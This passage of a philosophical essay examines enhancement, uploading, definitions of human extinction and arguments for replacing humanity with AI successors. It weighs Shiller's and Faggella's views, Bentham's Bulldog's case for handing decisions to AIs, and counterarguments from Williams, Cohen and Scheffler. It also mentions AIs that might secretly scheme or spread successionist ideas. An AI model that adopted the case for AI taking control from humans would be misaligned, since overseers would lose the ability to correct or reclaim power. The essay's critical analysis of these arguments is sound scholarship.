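In *Humanity's End*, Nick Agar accepts moderate enhancement but objects to radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond any present human. He bases his argument on what he calls species-relativism, the view that some experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. A person who became posthuman might therefore lose her reasons to care about what had mattered most to her.

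If a mother's mind ran a thousand times faster than her young son's, the ten seconds he took to answer a question would feel to her like nearly three hours. She might love him as much as ever, but they could hardly have a conversation. Enhanced people might also find human novels, jokes and sports slow or simple, and lose interest in the friends who still enjoyed them.

The mother could slow herself down when she was with him, as adults do when they play with children. An upload could do so literally, by running on less computing power. This would let them talk, but she would have to give up her advantage whenever she wanted to share a human life. In an economy that rewarded speed, she might not often be able to do this.

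Another reply is that people already go through a change like this. Children lose interest in their toys, and few adults regret it. Agar needs some way to distinguish growing up from becoming posthuman. One difference is that adults can tell children what growing up is like, whereas nobody has yet become posthuman. But that is only a reason for caution, and it would no longer apply once trustworthy people had become posthuman and could describe what they had kept.

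Species membership seems the wrong basis for Agar's argument. Silver's rich families might be unable to breed with anyone else and still love the same songs, while the fast-thinking mother could still have another child with her unenhanced husband. Agar's argument is stronger as a claim about minds. People value many things because of how human minds work, and a large enough change in the mind may destroy that value without anyone noticing until afterwards.

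### The Vatican's two documents of 2026

The Catholic Church entered this debate twice in 2026. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office, had unanimously approved a long study, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, in 2025. The commission's president, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, authorised its publication on 9 February 2026 with Pope Leo XIV's approval. The study distinguishes two movements that people often confuse.

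The commission defines transhumanism much as its supporters do, and names ageing and even death among the limits they hope to overcome. Transhumanists keep humans at the centre and want to perfect them, which the commission finds "both naive and arrogant". Posthumanists in the strict sense reject the idea that humans are central, doubt that any "human form" deserves to be preserved, and celebrate hybrids of human and machine. The commission calls this escapism that starts from "a radical devaluation of the human".

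The distinction is useful outside theology, but its terms can mislead. Bostrom wants people to become posthuman, but he is a transhumanist in the commission's sense because he wants this for the sake of things humans can value. A successionist who thinks it doesn't matter whether humans or machines inherit the future is closer to the commission's posthumanist. The commission rejects both movements and says that no "substitution or suppression of the human" can resolve the tensions of human life.

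The theologians also hold that the body is essential to a person's identity, not merely a carrier for the mind. On their view, a scanned copy could hardly be a complete human person, however well it remembered its past. They treat dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life, and they cite the experience of disabled people to argue against what they call transhumanist dreams of escaping the body's limits.

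In the third chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI dated 15 May, Leo XIV (2026) compares transhumanism and posthumanism to islands in an archipelago, because they are distinct but share assumptions about technology and a wish to transcend human limits. He describes transhumanism as the enhancement of people through medicine, devices and algorithms. He writes that posthumanism, especially in its radical forms, "goes further", as its proponents look forward to a stage of evolution at which humanity surpasses itself. He adds that such ideas can influence political and economic choices even when they are largely speculative.

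Leo opposes a view of the human being as something to perfect or surpass, because that view makes it easier to regard some lives as less useful or less worthy. He does not condemn the technology itself and welcomes progress that relieves suffering, so he would seem to have no objection to an implant that lets a paralysed man speak. He writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He says its essence is the capacity for relationship and love, and that Christians find the true "more than human" in God's grace.

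His warning about unworthy lives has a historical basis, since governments in the twentieth century sterilised people in the name of improving the population. Transhumanists reply that those programmes were coercive, whereas they want individuals to choose for themselves. But even when the state leaves the choice to individuals, other people's opinions can still harm them. If nearly all parents selected against deafness, the few who didn't might find schools and employers less willing to help their children.

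Leo's account of limits is harder to apply. He argues that removing all suffering would also extinguish love and desire, much as Fukuyama thinks that love needs jealousy. Plausibly, nobody can love without risking grief, but it doesn't follow that people need dementia, or that they need to die at 85 rather than 150. And if being human required only the capacity for relationship and love, a conscious upload could qualify. To exclude it, a Catholic would have to add the commission's claim about the body.

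### Whether enhanced people would rank above everyone else

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted a treaty in *Protecting the Endangered Human* because they feared that enhanced people would enslave or kill the unenhanced. They regard membership of the human species as central to human rights. Their Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would require countries to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm carrying a deliberate, inheritable genetic change. They argue that no scientist or company has the right to redesign humanity, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet could decide to do so.

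The draft also expresses the opposite fear, that ordinary people would deny cloned or altered children their human rights. Basing rights on species membership might make this more likely, because it would give people a reason to treat a child with the wrong genes as an outsider.

The treaty would also be a strange way to preserve the species. It would forbid creating a genetically edited child, who would belong to the species by any reasonable test, but not uploading, even though an upload isn't a member of the species. It also wouldn't forbid embryo selection, brain implants, the replacement of neurons or AI. Annas and colleagues wrote in 2002 with genetic engineering in mind, because it looked like the nearest danger then.

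Bostrom doubts that enhancement would produce two hostile camps. He expects a continuous range of differently modified people, overlapping with unmodified people. He points out that the tallest 90 per cent could already combine to enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. Laws already protect weak people, although citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence.

The example is reassuring because height makes little difference to power and most tall people have short relatives. It would be less reassuring if enhanced people held nearly all positions in the courts, the police and the army, and no longer needed anyone else's work. Uploads might also form a much more distinct group than people with edited genes, because a person is either uploaded or not, except partway through a gradual procedure.

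Another worry is that enhanced people might be entitled to privileges. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, notes that most people think it is permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human life. If the reason is that humans have greater mental powers, a being as far above us as we are above chimpanzees could give the same reason for killing one of us.

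McMahan shows that people already apply this principle inconsistently. Some humans have, from birth, mental capacities no greater than a chimpanzee's, yet nobody proposes taking their organs, even to save several other people. In his view, no one has yet explained how both beliefs can be right. If we base protection on species membership, we can protect disabled humans but have no grounds for protecting an upload. Basing it on mental capacity protects the upload but puts disabled people at risk, and perhaps eventually all unenhanced people.

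Buchanan treats being a person as a threshold in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), so anyone with the abilities that make someone a person has full moral status, and having more of those abilities doesn't raise it. Similarly, an 18-year-old citizen and a professor of politics each have one vote, although the professor knows much more.

Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's response fails. Most defenders of the threshold already believe in a step from animals to persons, so they need a reason why there couldn't be another step above it. Even if we can't imagine what would justify a higher status, that doesn't rule one out, since a chimpanzee can't imagine what justifies ours. Some philosophers reject levels of status. They hold that every being that can feel has moral status, and that differences in interests justify treating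 them differently. For example, a person who dies with forty years of plans ahead may lose more than a mouse does by dying. However, a posthuman with ten thousand years of plans might then lose more than any of us, so this view could also favor posthumans over us.

Even if Buchanan is right, the unenhanced would be safe only if the enhanced accepted his argument and acted on it. Slave owners often knew that their slaves could reason, speak and grieve, but still kept them enslaved.

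### What would count as extinction

A species can end even if its members have living descendants. The entomologist Willi Hennig proposed that when a species splits in two, the original ends and two new ones begin. Under his rule, *Homo sapiens* would end if Silver's rich families could no longer breed with everyone else, even if both groups were healthy. Our species might also end through slow change, if our descendants edited their genes for 50,000 years and became as different from us as we are from *Homo erectus*.

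Writers on the long-term future define disaster in terms that cover more than biological humans. Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life or its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but he includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agent that humans create.

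In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher and historian Émile Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. If the population falls to zero but someone could bring the species back, the extinction is only demographic.

Suppose all eight billion people choose destructive uploading, so no biological humans remain. In the best version of this future, the uploads are conscious, free and prosperous. In another, they are conscious but work for ever at the near-subsistence wages of Hanson's economy. In a third, they behave like people but feel nothing.

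| Future populated only by uploads | Bostrom | Ord | Torres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious and flourishing | No catastrophe | No catastrophe, since humanity includes them | Terminal but not final extinction |
| Conscious but trapped in poverty | Catastrophe, since their potential is lost | Catastrophe, for the same reason | Terminal but not final extinction |
| Without any experience | Catastrophe if the potential that matters needs experience | Catastrophe if moral agents must be conscious | Terminal, and final if successors must be conscious |

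The entries for Torres would change if the uploads kept frozen human embryos and the means to raise them. The extinction would then be demographic, and the uploads could reverse it at any time.

In the first of these futures, Bostrom and Ord would say there had been no catastrophe and Torres would say our species had permanently ended, even if they agreed about every fact and about whether anyone had died. All eight billion people might have survived on a psychological view of identity, but none of them would have on Olson's view.

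Forecasts of "human extinction" are ambiguous when it is unclear whether enhanced and uploaded people count as human. If one expert puts the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and another at 20, they may disagree about how dangerous AI is, or the second may be including futures in which people have turned themselves into something else.

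## Moral arguments for and against replacement by AI

People who expect a future without humans can disagree about whether it would be bad. Successionists accept or welcome it, but their arguments support different kinds of replacement. One argument for letting AIs steer the future (control succession) is that they would make better decisions than people. One argument for letting their experiences replace ours (experiential succession) is that they would have better lives. Only the second argument requires AIs to be capable of feeling.

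### Who favours replacement

Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk quarrelled over this question at Musk's birthday party in 2015. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In a press account quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Page called Musk a speciesist, someone who favours his own species merely because he belongs to it, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Neither account comes from Page, so both are weak evidence of what he believes.

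In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a February 2026 talk, Richard Sutton calls AI the universe's inevitable next big step and wants people to embrace it with courage and pride. A journalist once asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes his reply that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. Its supporters want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, and Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In a passage that appears in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he argues from physics that the universe favours matter that captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and that people should speed this process up. But a wildfire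 also turns free energy into entropy, and that is no reason to help it spread. Even if the physics correctly describes what tends to happen, it doesn't show that this is good.

Someone can sympathize with e/acc without being a successionist. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". But in his manifesto, which Kulveit quotes, he insists that people will always be the masters of technology.

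Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposia on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. In 2025, one took place in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge and another, in September, at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's reporter met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the New York event. Some attendees wanted to enhance humans. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learnt from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

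A symposium on successionism attracts people who are interested in the idea, so it can't show how common the view is among AI researchers. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks that few people hold the view but that those who do have great influence.

### Shiller's case for human extinction

The most careful argument for experiential succession comes from a philosopher. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), reasons as follows:

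1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to make these minds without human failings such as disease, cruelty and prejudice.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
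4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures could use them to live better lives than humans can.

Shiller concludes that humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial successors. He rules out force and suicide, and would let anyone who wanted children have them. Humanity would dwindle over several generations, living alongside its successors. He doesn't claim that people have a duty to do this, only that it would be the good and decent thing to do.

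Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with a common view about climate policy. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for those who live in 200 years. Yet a different climate policy would change who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who suffered would owe their existence to the harmful policy. If that policy is still wrong, the reason must be that other, better lives could have taken the place of theirs. Shiller argues that, for the same reason, we should create better lives when we can.

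Someone could accept the climate example but reject Shiller's conclusion by holding that we owe whoever comes after us a decent life, not the best possible one. A ruined climate might push people below that standard, while an ordinary human life in good conditions meets it. A problem with this view is that it would allow us to turn wonderful future lives into merely decent ones for a small gain. But Shiller's premise also has the odd consequence that if his artificial creatures learnt to design still happier ones, they would have the same reason to step aside, and so would their successors.

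Critics might say that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller answers that building a good mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing one that evolved for survival, and that even perfected humans would need farmland and living space. The modest results of drugs and brain implants so far support his claim that minds are hard to repair, but they don't show that minds are easy to build to order. Developers shape an AI's character through training, so they can't simply choose to leave out a trait like cruelty.

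Others might think that imperfections give life depth. Shiller grants that overcoming obstacles can make a life better, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have the ideal amount of misery. Designers could give artificial creatures whatever limits were good for them, including failure in love.

His ban on force causes a practical problem, because voluntary extinction would need almost everyone's agreement in every generation. Suppose 99 per cent of people agreed to have no children, and the remaining 80 million ignored him. If their numbers doubled every fifty years, there would be eight billion humans again in about 330 years, nearly all descended from people who had wanted children.

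Shiller's argument is also hard to confine to humans. He considers it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures, which would end wild animals' suffering. He suggests that sceptics might take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his premises, and many will find a premise easier to reject once they see what the argument implies for animals.

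### AIs as humanity's children

Sutton and Moravec both compare AIs with children. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reports Sutton's hope that AI agents, like children growing up, might teach us something fundamental. He has asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents would not want one, but they do restrain their children, and they would probably want the police to stop a grown-up son who was about to kill someone.

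Comparing AIs to children also has consequences that AI companies might not welcome. Nobody may own or sell a child, or make it work all day without pay. If AIs are our children, we have duties towards them now, as well as reasons to let them inherit the world later. They would also have duties towards us, as children do towards their parents, and the comparison would not justify killing us to inherit the world.

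Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. But whether an AI feels anything doesn't depend on how people regard it.

Robin Hanson made a stronger version of the argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), where he pointed out that our biological descendants would also change their values and take power from older generations. A medieval monk might be horrified by modern Europe, and we might be horrified by the people of the year 3000. If we accept such changes in our descendants, it is hard to object to AIs merely because they would think differently from us.

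But the monk and a modern European both love their parents, fear pain and grieve for the dead, because they have similar brains. Each generation also brings up the next and has decades to argue with it. Hanson is right that nobody can demand that values stay fixed for ever, but this doesn't make every change equally acceptable.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella thinks only a "worthy successor" should replace humanity. According to an account of his San Francisco symposium reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an AI so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it, and not humanity, to determine the future of life. His two main criteria are consciousness and autopoiesis, by which he means a capacity to keep developing new abilities and forms of life. In New York he compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and suggested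 that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further.

Replacing people with happier beings would lose something even if total happiness rose, because people are the ones who have the experiences. An argument for replacement based on total happiness values people only as a means to that happiness.

Faggella's definition is also unclear about who "you" refers to. If everyone on Earth had to gladly prefer a successor, probably no successor would qualify. If a laboratory's staff could decide, everyone else would lose control of the future without having a say.

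Alexander's requirements overlap with Faggella's. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, existed as distinct individuals and cared about art, science and philosophy. He doesn't expect an AI to have these traits automatically. Music, for example, may be a side effect of how human brains developed, so an AI trained solely for one goal might not care about it. Alexander adds that a successor worth having would not replace us by force.

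### The case for handing decisions to AIs

An AI could make better decisions than humans without being a better subject of experience. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a June 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for control succession. The blogger expects AIs to become more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. Evolution shaped humans without moral aims, whereas developers can aim to make AIs compassionate and honest. A world with superintelligence would also face hard decisions that might be too urgent for a human committee.

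Bentham's Bulldog wants these AIs to examine moral arguments and change their values in response, because every past society made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably does too. If the ancient Egyptians had locked in their values permanently, we would still live by them. Under this proposal, people would hand over most decisions only after thorough testing. The AIs would need to have stable preferences, show good judgement in smaller tasks such as running a company, and give strong evidence that they were not secretly scheming.

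The case for replacement depends heavily on how bad a future under human control would be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a sensible compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without such guidance would have less than a tenth of that. Continued human control would likely lead to the second kind of world, which on these guesses would have less than 1 per cent of the possible value.

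If a failed handover to AI were worth nothing and human control achieved less than 2 per cent of what was possible, a handover with only a 2 per cent chance of producing the best world would be the better bet. But if human control achieved 50 per cent, the handover would need more than a 50 per cent chance. These numbers are guesses, and a failed handover could be worse than worthless if the AI were hostile.

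It would also be hard to know which AI to trust. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI reasons better than the best humans do. But the reason for the proposal is that humans, including philosophers, are unreliable about the deepest moral questions. If the AI recommended something that nearly every philosopher found monstrous, they would have to decide whether it had discovered a moral truth or made a mistake.

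Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to superintelligent AIs with electing representatives. Voters can remove a representative at the next election, but people might never be able to take power back from the AIs. As a compromise, the post proposes leaving the solar system to humans and letting AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies, so they would give up little that they want, provided the AIs kept to the agreement.

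### Taking humanity's side

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive and conclude, after careful study, that the universe would be better off without us. If some humans were persuaded, Williams thought the rest could reasonably ask them, "Which side are you on?"

Williams argued that things matter to particular beings, and that humans matter to us. He didn't claim that humans matter most to the universe, which has no point of view. A successionist who tries to weigh humans against AIs from no particular point of view is still using human ideas of what is valuable.

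Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularized the term "speciesism", replied that people also ask which side someone is on in wars and ethnic conflicts, often to stop them asking who is right. He argued that a white person who put white people first because they were "his side" would be a racist, and he saw no reason why loyalty to a species should be an excuse when loyalty to a race is not.

This is a serious reply when two groups already exist and one wants to mistreat the other. If conscious AIs existed, it would be wrong to torture them for our amusement, and being human would be no excuse. But deciding not to create successors doesn't mistreat anyone, because the successors don't exist, just as a couple who choose not to have children aren't discriminating against the children they might have had.

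Alexander makes a related point by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are, but he thinks even Page would want us to defend ourselves. We wouldn't call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The right to life protects whoever is under attack, including peaceful AIs attacked by humans.

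The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for keeping humanity that doesn't rely on species. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argued that when something valuable exists, we have reason to keep it, even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. For example, a museum should not melt down a fine bronze statue to cast a slightly finer one from the metal. Cohen also valued some things for their part in his life, such as an old eraser he would not have swapped for a new one.

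Cohen did not think this preference for existing things was absolute. A curator who refused a statue 10 per cent finer might accept one ten times as fine, and Shiller expects the improvement in artificial lives to be very large. If Shiller is right, Cohen's argument may not rule out replacement, though it does raise the benefit needed to justify it.

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery's comparison with family holds up better when the supposed gain from replacement is very large. A mother wouldn't exchange her daughter for another girl, however much happier and cleverer, and she doesn't need to believe that her daughter is objectively the best. People may love humanity in a similar way.

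Most people, though, feel far more love for their own children than for humans who will live in 10,000 years. Family love also has limits. A mother may feed her daughter before a stranger's child, but she may not steal the other child's food. The comparison with family love gives people a good reason not to replace humanity, but it does not justify mistreating AIs that already exist.

### Whether AIs could carry on what humans began

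The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of the meaning in people's lives depends on the existence of later generations. He offered two thought experiments. In one, you live a full life but know that a disaster will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. In the other, nobody dies early, but everyone is infertile, so the people now alive are the last. Scheffler thought either discovery would fill people with despair and make many of their projects pointless. For example, someone looking for a cancer treatment that might take a century to find would have little reason to continue.

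If Scheffler is right, a plan to end humanity would harm people as soon as they believed it would succeed, even if no one died early. This casts doubt on Shiller's claim that extinction would do us little harm.

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses Scheffler's argument to make a case for machines. The infertility case upsets us even when we imagine the extinction of strangers, so our concern can't depend on passing on our own genes. Danaher thinks we want someone to continue our projects and to care about roughly what we care about, and sufficiently human-like robots could do both. They could finish the cancer research, for example, though it would no longer help patients if no humans were left. Robots might also protect our art and science better than humans can, because disease wouldn't threaten them. Danaher doesn't insist that robots replace children, and accepts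 that both could coexist.

Danaher's argument supports only successors who would read our books and understand why we wrote them. It does not support replacement by a being as far above us as we are above rodents, the kind Faggella has in mind. If such a being found human history dull, it would leave our projects unfinished, as they would be if an asteroid wiped us out.

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argued that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the right response to such value is to preserve it. This gives people a reason to ensure there are future generations, but not a duty to create as many happy people as possible. A robot civilisation might satisfy Frick if he wants to preserve science and morality, but not if he wants to preserve a living species.

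### The evidence on AI consciousness

Most arguments for experiential succession assume that the successors would be conscious, and no one can yet show that an AI is. Shiller calls doubt about AI consciousness "very reasonable" but warns critics not to rely on it alone, because better science might remove it and leave them without an objection.

Asking an AI whether it is conscious doesn't settle the question. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test that asks a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, which a being without experience might find hard to grasp. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, point out that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. Their training data includes what millions of humans wrote about their inner lives, so the models could give convincing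 answers whether or not they felt anything.

Researchers look for signs of consciousness in how AI systems work. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems for 14 indicators drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. Their analysis suggested that none of the systems was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which biological theories deny.

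In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether the company's Claude models could notice changes in their own internal activity. He inserted a pattern representing a concept and asked the model whether it detected an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is evidence that a model's reports about itself are sometimes more than imitation. But a system might monitor its own states without feeling them, as a car's computer monitors the engine.

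A January 2026 assessment by the research group Rethink Priorities, on which Shiller worked, combined evidence under many competing views of consciousness. It found that the evidence weighed against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did for a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Language models have changed since 2024. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel predicted in 2025 that developers would soon build systems that some leading theories classed as conscious and others did not, and that there would be no way to tell which theories were right.

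Suppose a proposed successor has a 20 per cent chance of being conscious, and a world of conscious successors would be ten times as good as a human one. Replacement then has twice the expected value of keeping the human world, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that replacement would leave a world in which nobody felt anything.

Even someone willing to take that gamble has a good reason to wait. If civilisation could last a billion years, a century spent finding out whether AIs are conscious would use up one ten-millionth of that time. Kulveit similarly argues that replacement might irreversibly destroy things whose value we don't yet understand. A successionist could answer that rival developers won't wait, but that would be a reason to try to coordinate them before accepting the gamble.

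### A successor as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça think human extinction would be a terrible loss, and propose artificial successors only as a fallback if a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change or an incurable virus, made extinction unavoidable. Humanoid robots would observe particular people and copy their voices, memories, tastes and affections. An algorithm would help decide which human traits to keep, so the robots might be less violent than we are.

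These robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça argue that the robots would still save part of what extinction would otherwise destroy. They could act morally towards one another and look after human knowledge. They might also restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards new conscious beings.

The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* accepts that planning for the worst can be sensible, but objects that the effort of creating AI successors as insurance against human extinction might do more good if it went into preventing extinction. The insurance might also fail if a hostile AI caused the disaster, because that AI would compete with the successors for computers. If humans already had friendly AIs strong enough to stop a hostile one, those AIs could presumably save the humans too.

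The commentary also asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, able to write novels or play the piano brilliantly but aware of nothing. Probably few would, and a planet of such sleepwalkers seems little better. Its main value would be the chance of bringing conscious life back, and frozen human embryos with machines able to raise children would do that more directly.

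The case for AI successors as insurance against human extinction is much stronger if the successors are conscious. If they also continued particular people's memories and characters, those people would, on a psychological view of identity, survive the end of their species. The commentary calls this a "benign" form of extinction. But even if such successors were a perfect safeguard, that would not be a reason to cause human extinction.

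### Humans and digital minds side by side

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest that conscious machines might need far fewer resources than humans, run much faster and enjoy more intense pleasures. If so, maximizing wellbeing would mean giving them all resources.

Departing from that policy would sacrifice very little. Suppose the same resources can support either 1,000 humans with a wellbeing of 50 each or 10,000 digital minds with a wellbeing of 90 each.

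| Share of resources for humans | Humans | Digital minds | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 9,000 | 815,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 9,900 | 891,500 |
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 | 900,000 |

Keeping 1 per cent for humans lowers the total by less than 1 per cent. In a population of a thousand, that would leave only ten humans, but Shulman and Bostrom had a much larger economy in mind. They suggested that humans could keep one part in 10,000 of the resources of space and still be far richer than today. The digital minds would have nearly everything, and neither side would have to disappear. Shiller himself allows for small communities of humans, but only a token number, for the sake of diversity.

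Sharing political power with digital minds is harder than sharing wealth with them. If every copy of a digital citizen could vote, then in a country with ten million human voters, anyone who could afford the computers could make eleven million copies and control the next election. But a law that denied copies the vote would exclude beings whose interests might count as much as ours.

Bentham's Bulldog welcomes the prospect that numerous digital minds with political rights would eventually make nearly all the decisions. Shulman and Bostrom saw more need to limit copying or change the voting system. Humans could protect themselves with rights that no majority could remove, but if AIs also ran the courts and the police, those rights would last only as long as the AIs respected them.

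### Whether the same objections apply to uploads and enhanced people

A critic who rejects AI successors may also have to reject some of the futures that transhumanists hope for.

| Objection | AI successors | Uploads | Radically enhanced descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| They might feel nothing | Applies | Applies | Hardly applies while they have living brains |
| They are not human by species | Applies | Applies | Applies only if they become a new species |
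| They would abandon human projects | Depends on their values | Unlikely at first | Becomes more likely as they change |
| They would destroy existing things of value | Applies if humans disappear | Depends on whether people survive uploading | Depends on what they keep |
| Nobody consented to them | Applies if a few developers decide | Applies to people whom uploads push aside | Applies to people whom they push aside |

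Someone who objects to AIs because they are not *Homo sapiens* must also object to an upload who misses her friends. Williams's question is little help here, because she might sincerely say that she was on our side. Panickssery's comparison is more favorable to the upload, since a man whose sister uploaded herself might go on loving her as his sister, whatever philosophers said about her identity.

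Someone who objects to replacement by AI only because AIs might lack consciousness, love or curiosity has to accept replacement by an AI that clearly had all three. The same critic should also worry about enhanced people, who might edit themselves over many generations until they no longer cared about friendship or beauty. Their descendants would be human by descent but could be worse heirs than a robot that cared about both.

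No single objection rules out every AI successor while permitting every kind of enhancement. The strongest defence of enhancement over replacement is that people who enhance themselves gradually can stop when they dislike the results, and keep most of what they value in the meantime. That advantage would disappear if the changes were sudden or irreversible, or if competition left people no choice.

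### Why successionism spreads

Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, attributes the growth of successionism to psychological pressure on people who work in AI. Many know the arguments that AI could end in catastrophe, but they work on making it more powerful and still want to think of themselves as good people. Successionism removes this tension by letting them see the catastrophe as progress and themselves as its heroes.

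Kulveit thinks the ideology of replacement by AI draws on ideas people already hold. The loss of humanity seems less tragic to someone who believes humans are cruel and ruin nature. Someone who admires the struggle against racism may come to see the defence of humanity as another prejudice. The belief that history moves in one direction makes resistance seem pointless. AI systems may also spread such ideas, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win a user's sympathy.

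Kulveit offers no measurements, such as a survey showing that AI developers who feel more conflict are more likely to become successionists. Even if he is right about why people become successionists, that has no bearing on whether the view is true. A student may believe a theorem because she admires her teacher, and the theorem can still be correct. Kulveit says he is setting that question aside, although he considers successionism false and dangerous. One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety.

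His account does affect how much the number of believers should count as evidence. If, say, the same 30 per cent of AI developers would find successionism attractive whether it were true or false, their support would be no evidence either way. The same caution applies to its opponents, because humans would probably want humanity to continue whether or not the arguments for replacing it were sound.

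## What philosophers, scientists and the public answer in surveys

Opinions matter even where they are poor evidence of the truth, because a plan to keep pace with AI through brain implants would fail if hardly anyone wanted the implants. Surveys can also show whether an intuition changes with the wording of a question, which would make it a poor basis for an argument. Most surveys on uploading and enhancement are about technology that doesn't exist yet, so the answers depend heavily on what people imagine.

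### Philosophers on uploading

In October and November 2020, the philosophy index PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. One of the 100 items in its *Survey questions* was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 1,000 of them answered it, and almost twice as many chose death as survival. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

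| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mind uploading | Death 54.2%, survival 27.5%, other 18.4% |
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | Death 40.1%, survival 35.2%, other 24.8% |
| Personal identity | Psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9%, other 26.6% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, other views 34.7% |
| Whether some future AI systems are conscious | Yes 39.2%, no 26.8% |
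| Extended mind | Yes 51.3%, no 37.1% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible 64.2%, impermissible 19.5% |

On the further-fact view, identity depends on something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul. According to the identity theory of consciousness, mental states are brain states. Philosophers could endorse more than one answer, so some totals exceed 100 per cent.

The psychological view of identity is the most popular, and it seems to support the idea that a person would survive uploading. Yet even if everyone who chose survival holds this view, more than a third of its supporters must have answered differently. Some of them may doubt that an upload would have a mind, since only a third of the philosophers are functionalists.

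The teletransporter question helps to separate doubts about computers from doubts about copying. A teletransporter works like the *Star Trek* transporter, so whoever steps out has an ordinary living brain. Answers to the teletransporter and uploading questions were strongly correlated (0.65). If everyone who thinks the teletransporter would kill them thinks the same of uploading, then about three-quarters of those who call uploading death think that even being copied into a living body would kill them.

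In the uploading question, "replaced" could mean one neuron at a time over several years or the whole brain in a second, and Chalmers is much more confident that the person would survive the first. Followers of Parfit might think that the person dies but keeps everything that matters, and neither "survival" nor "death" describes that view well.

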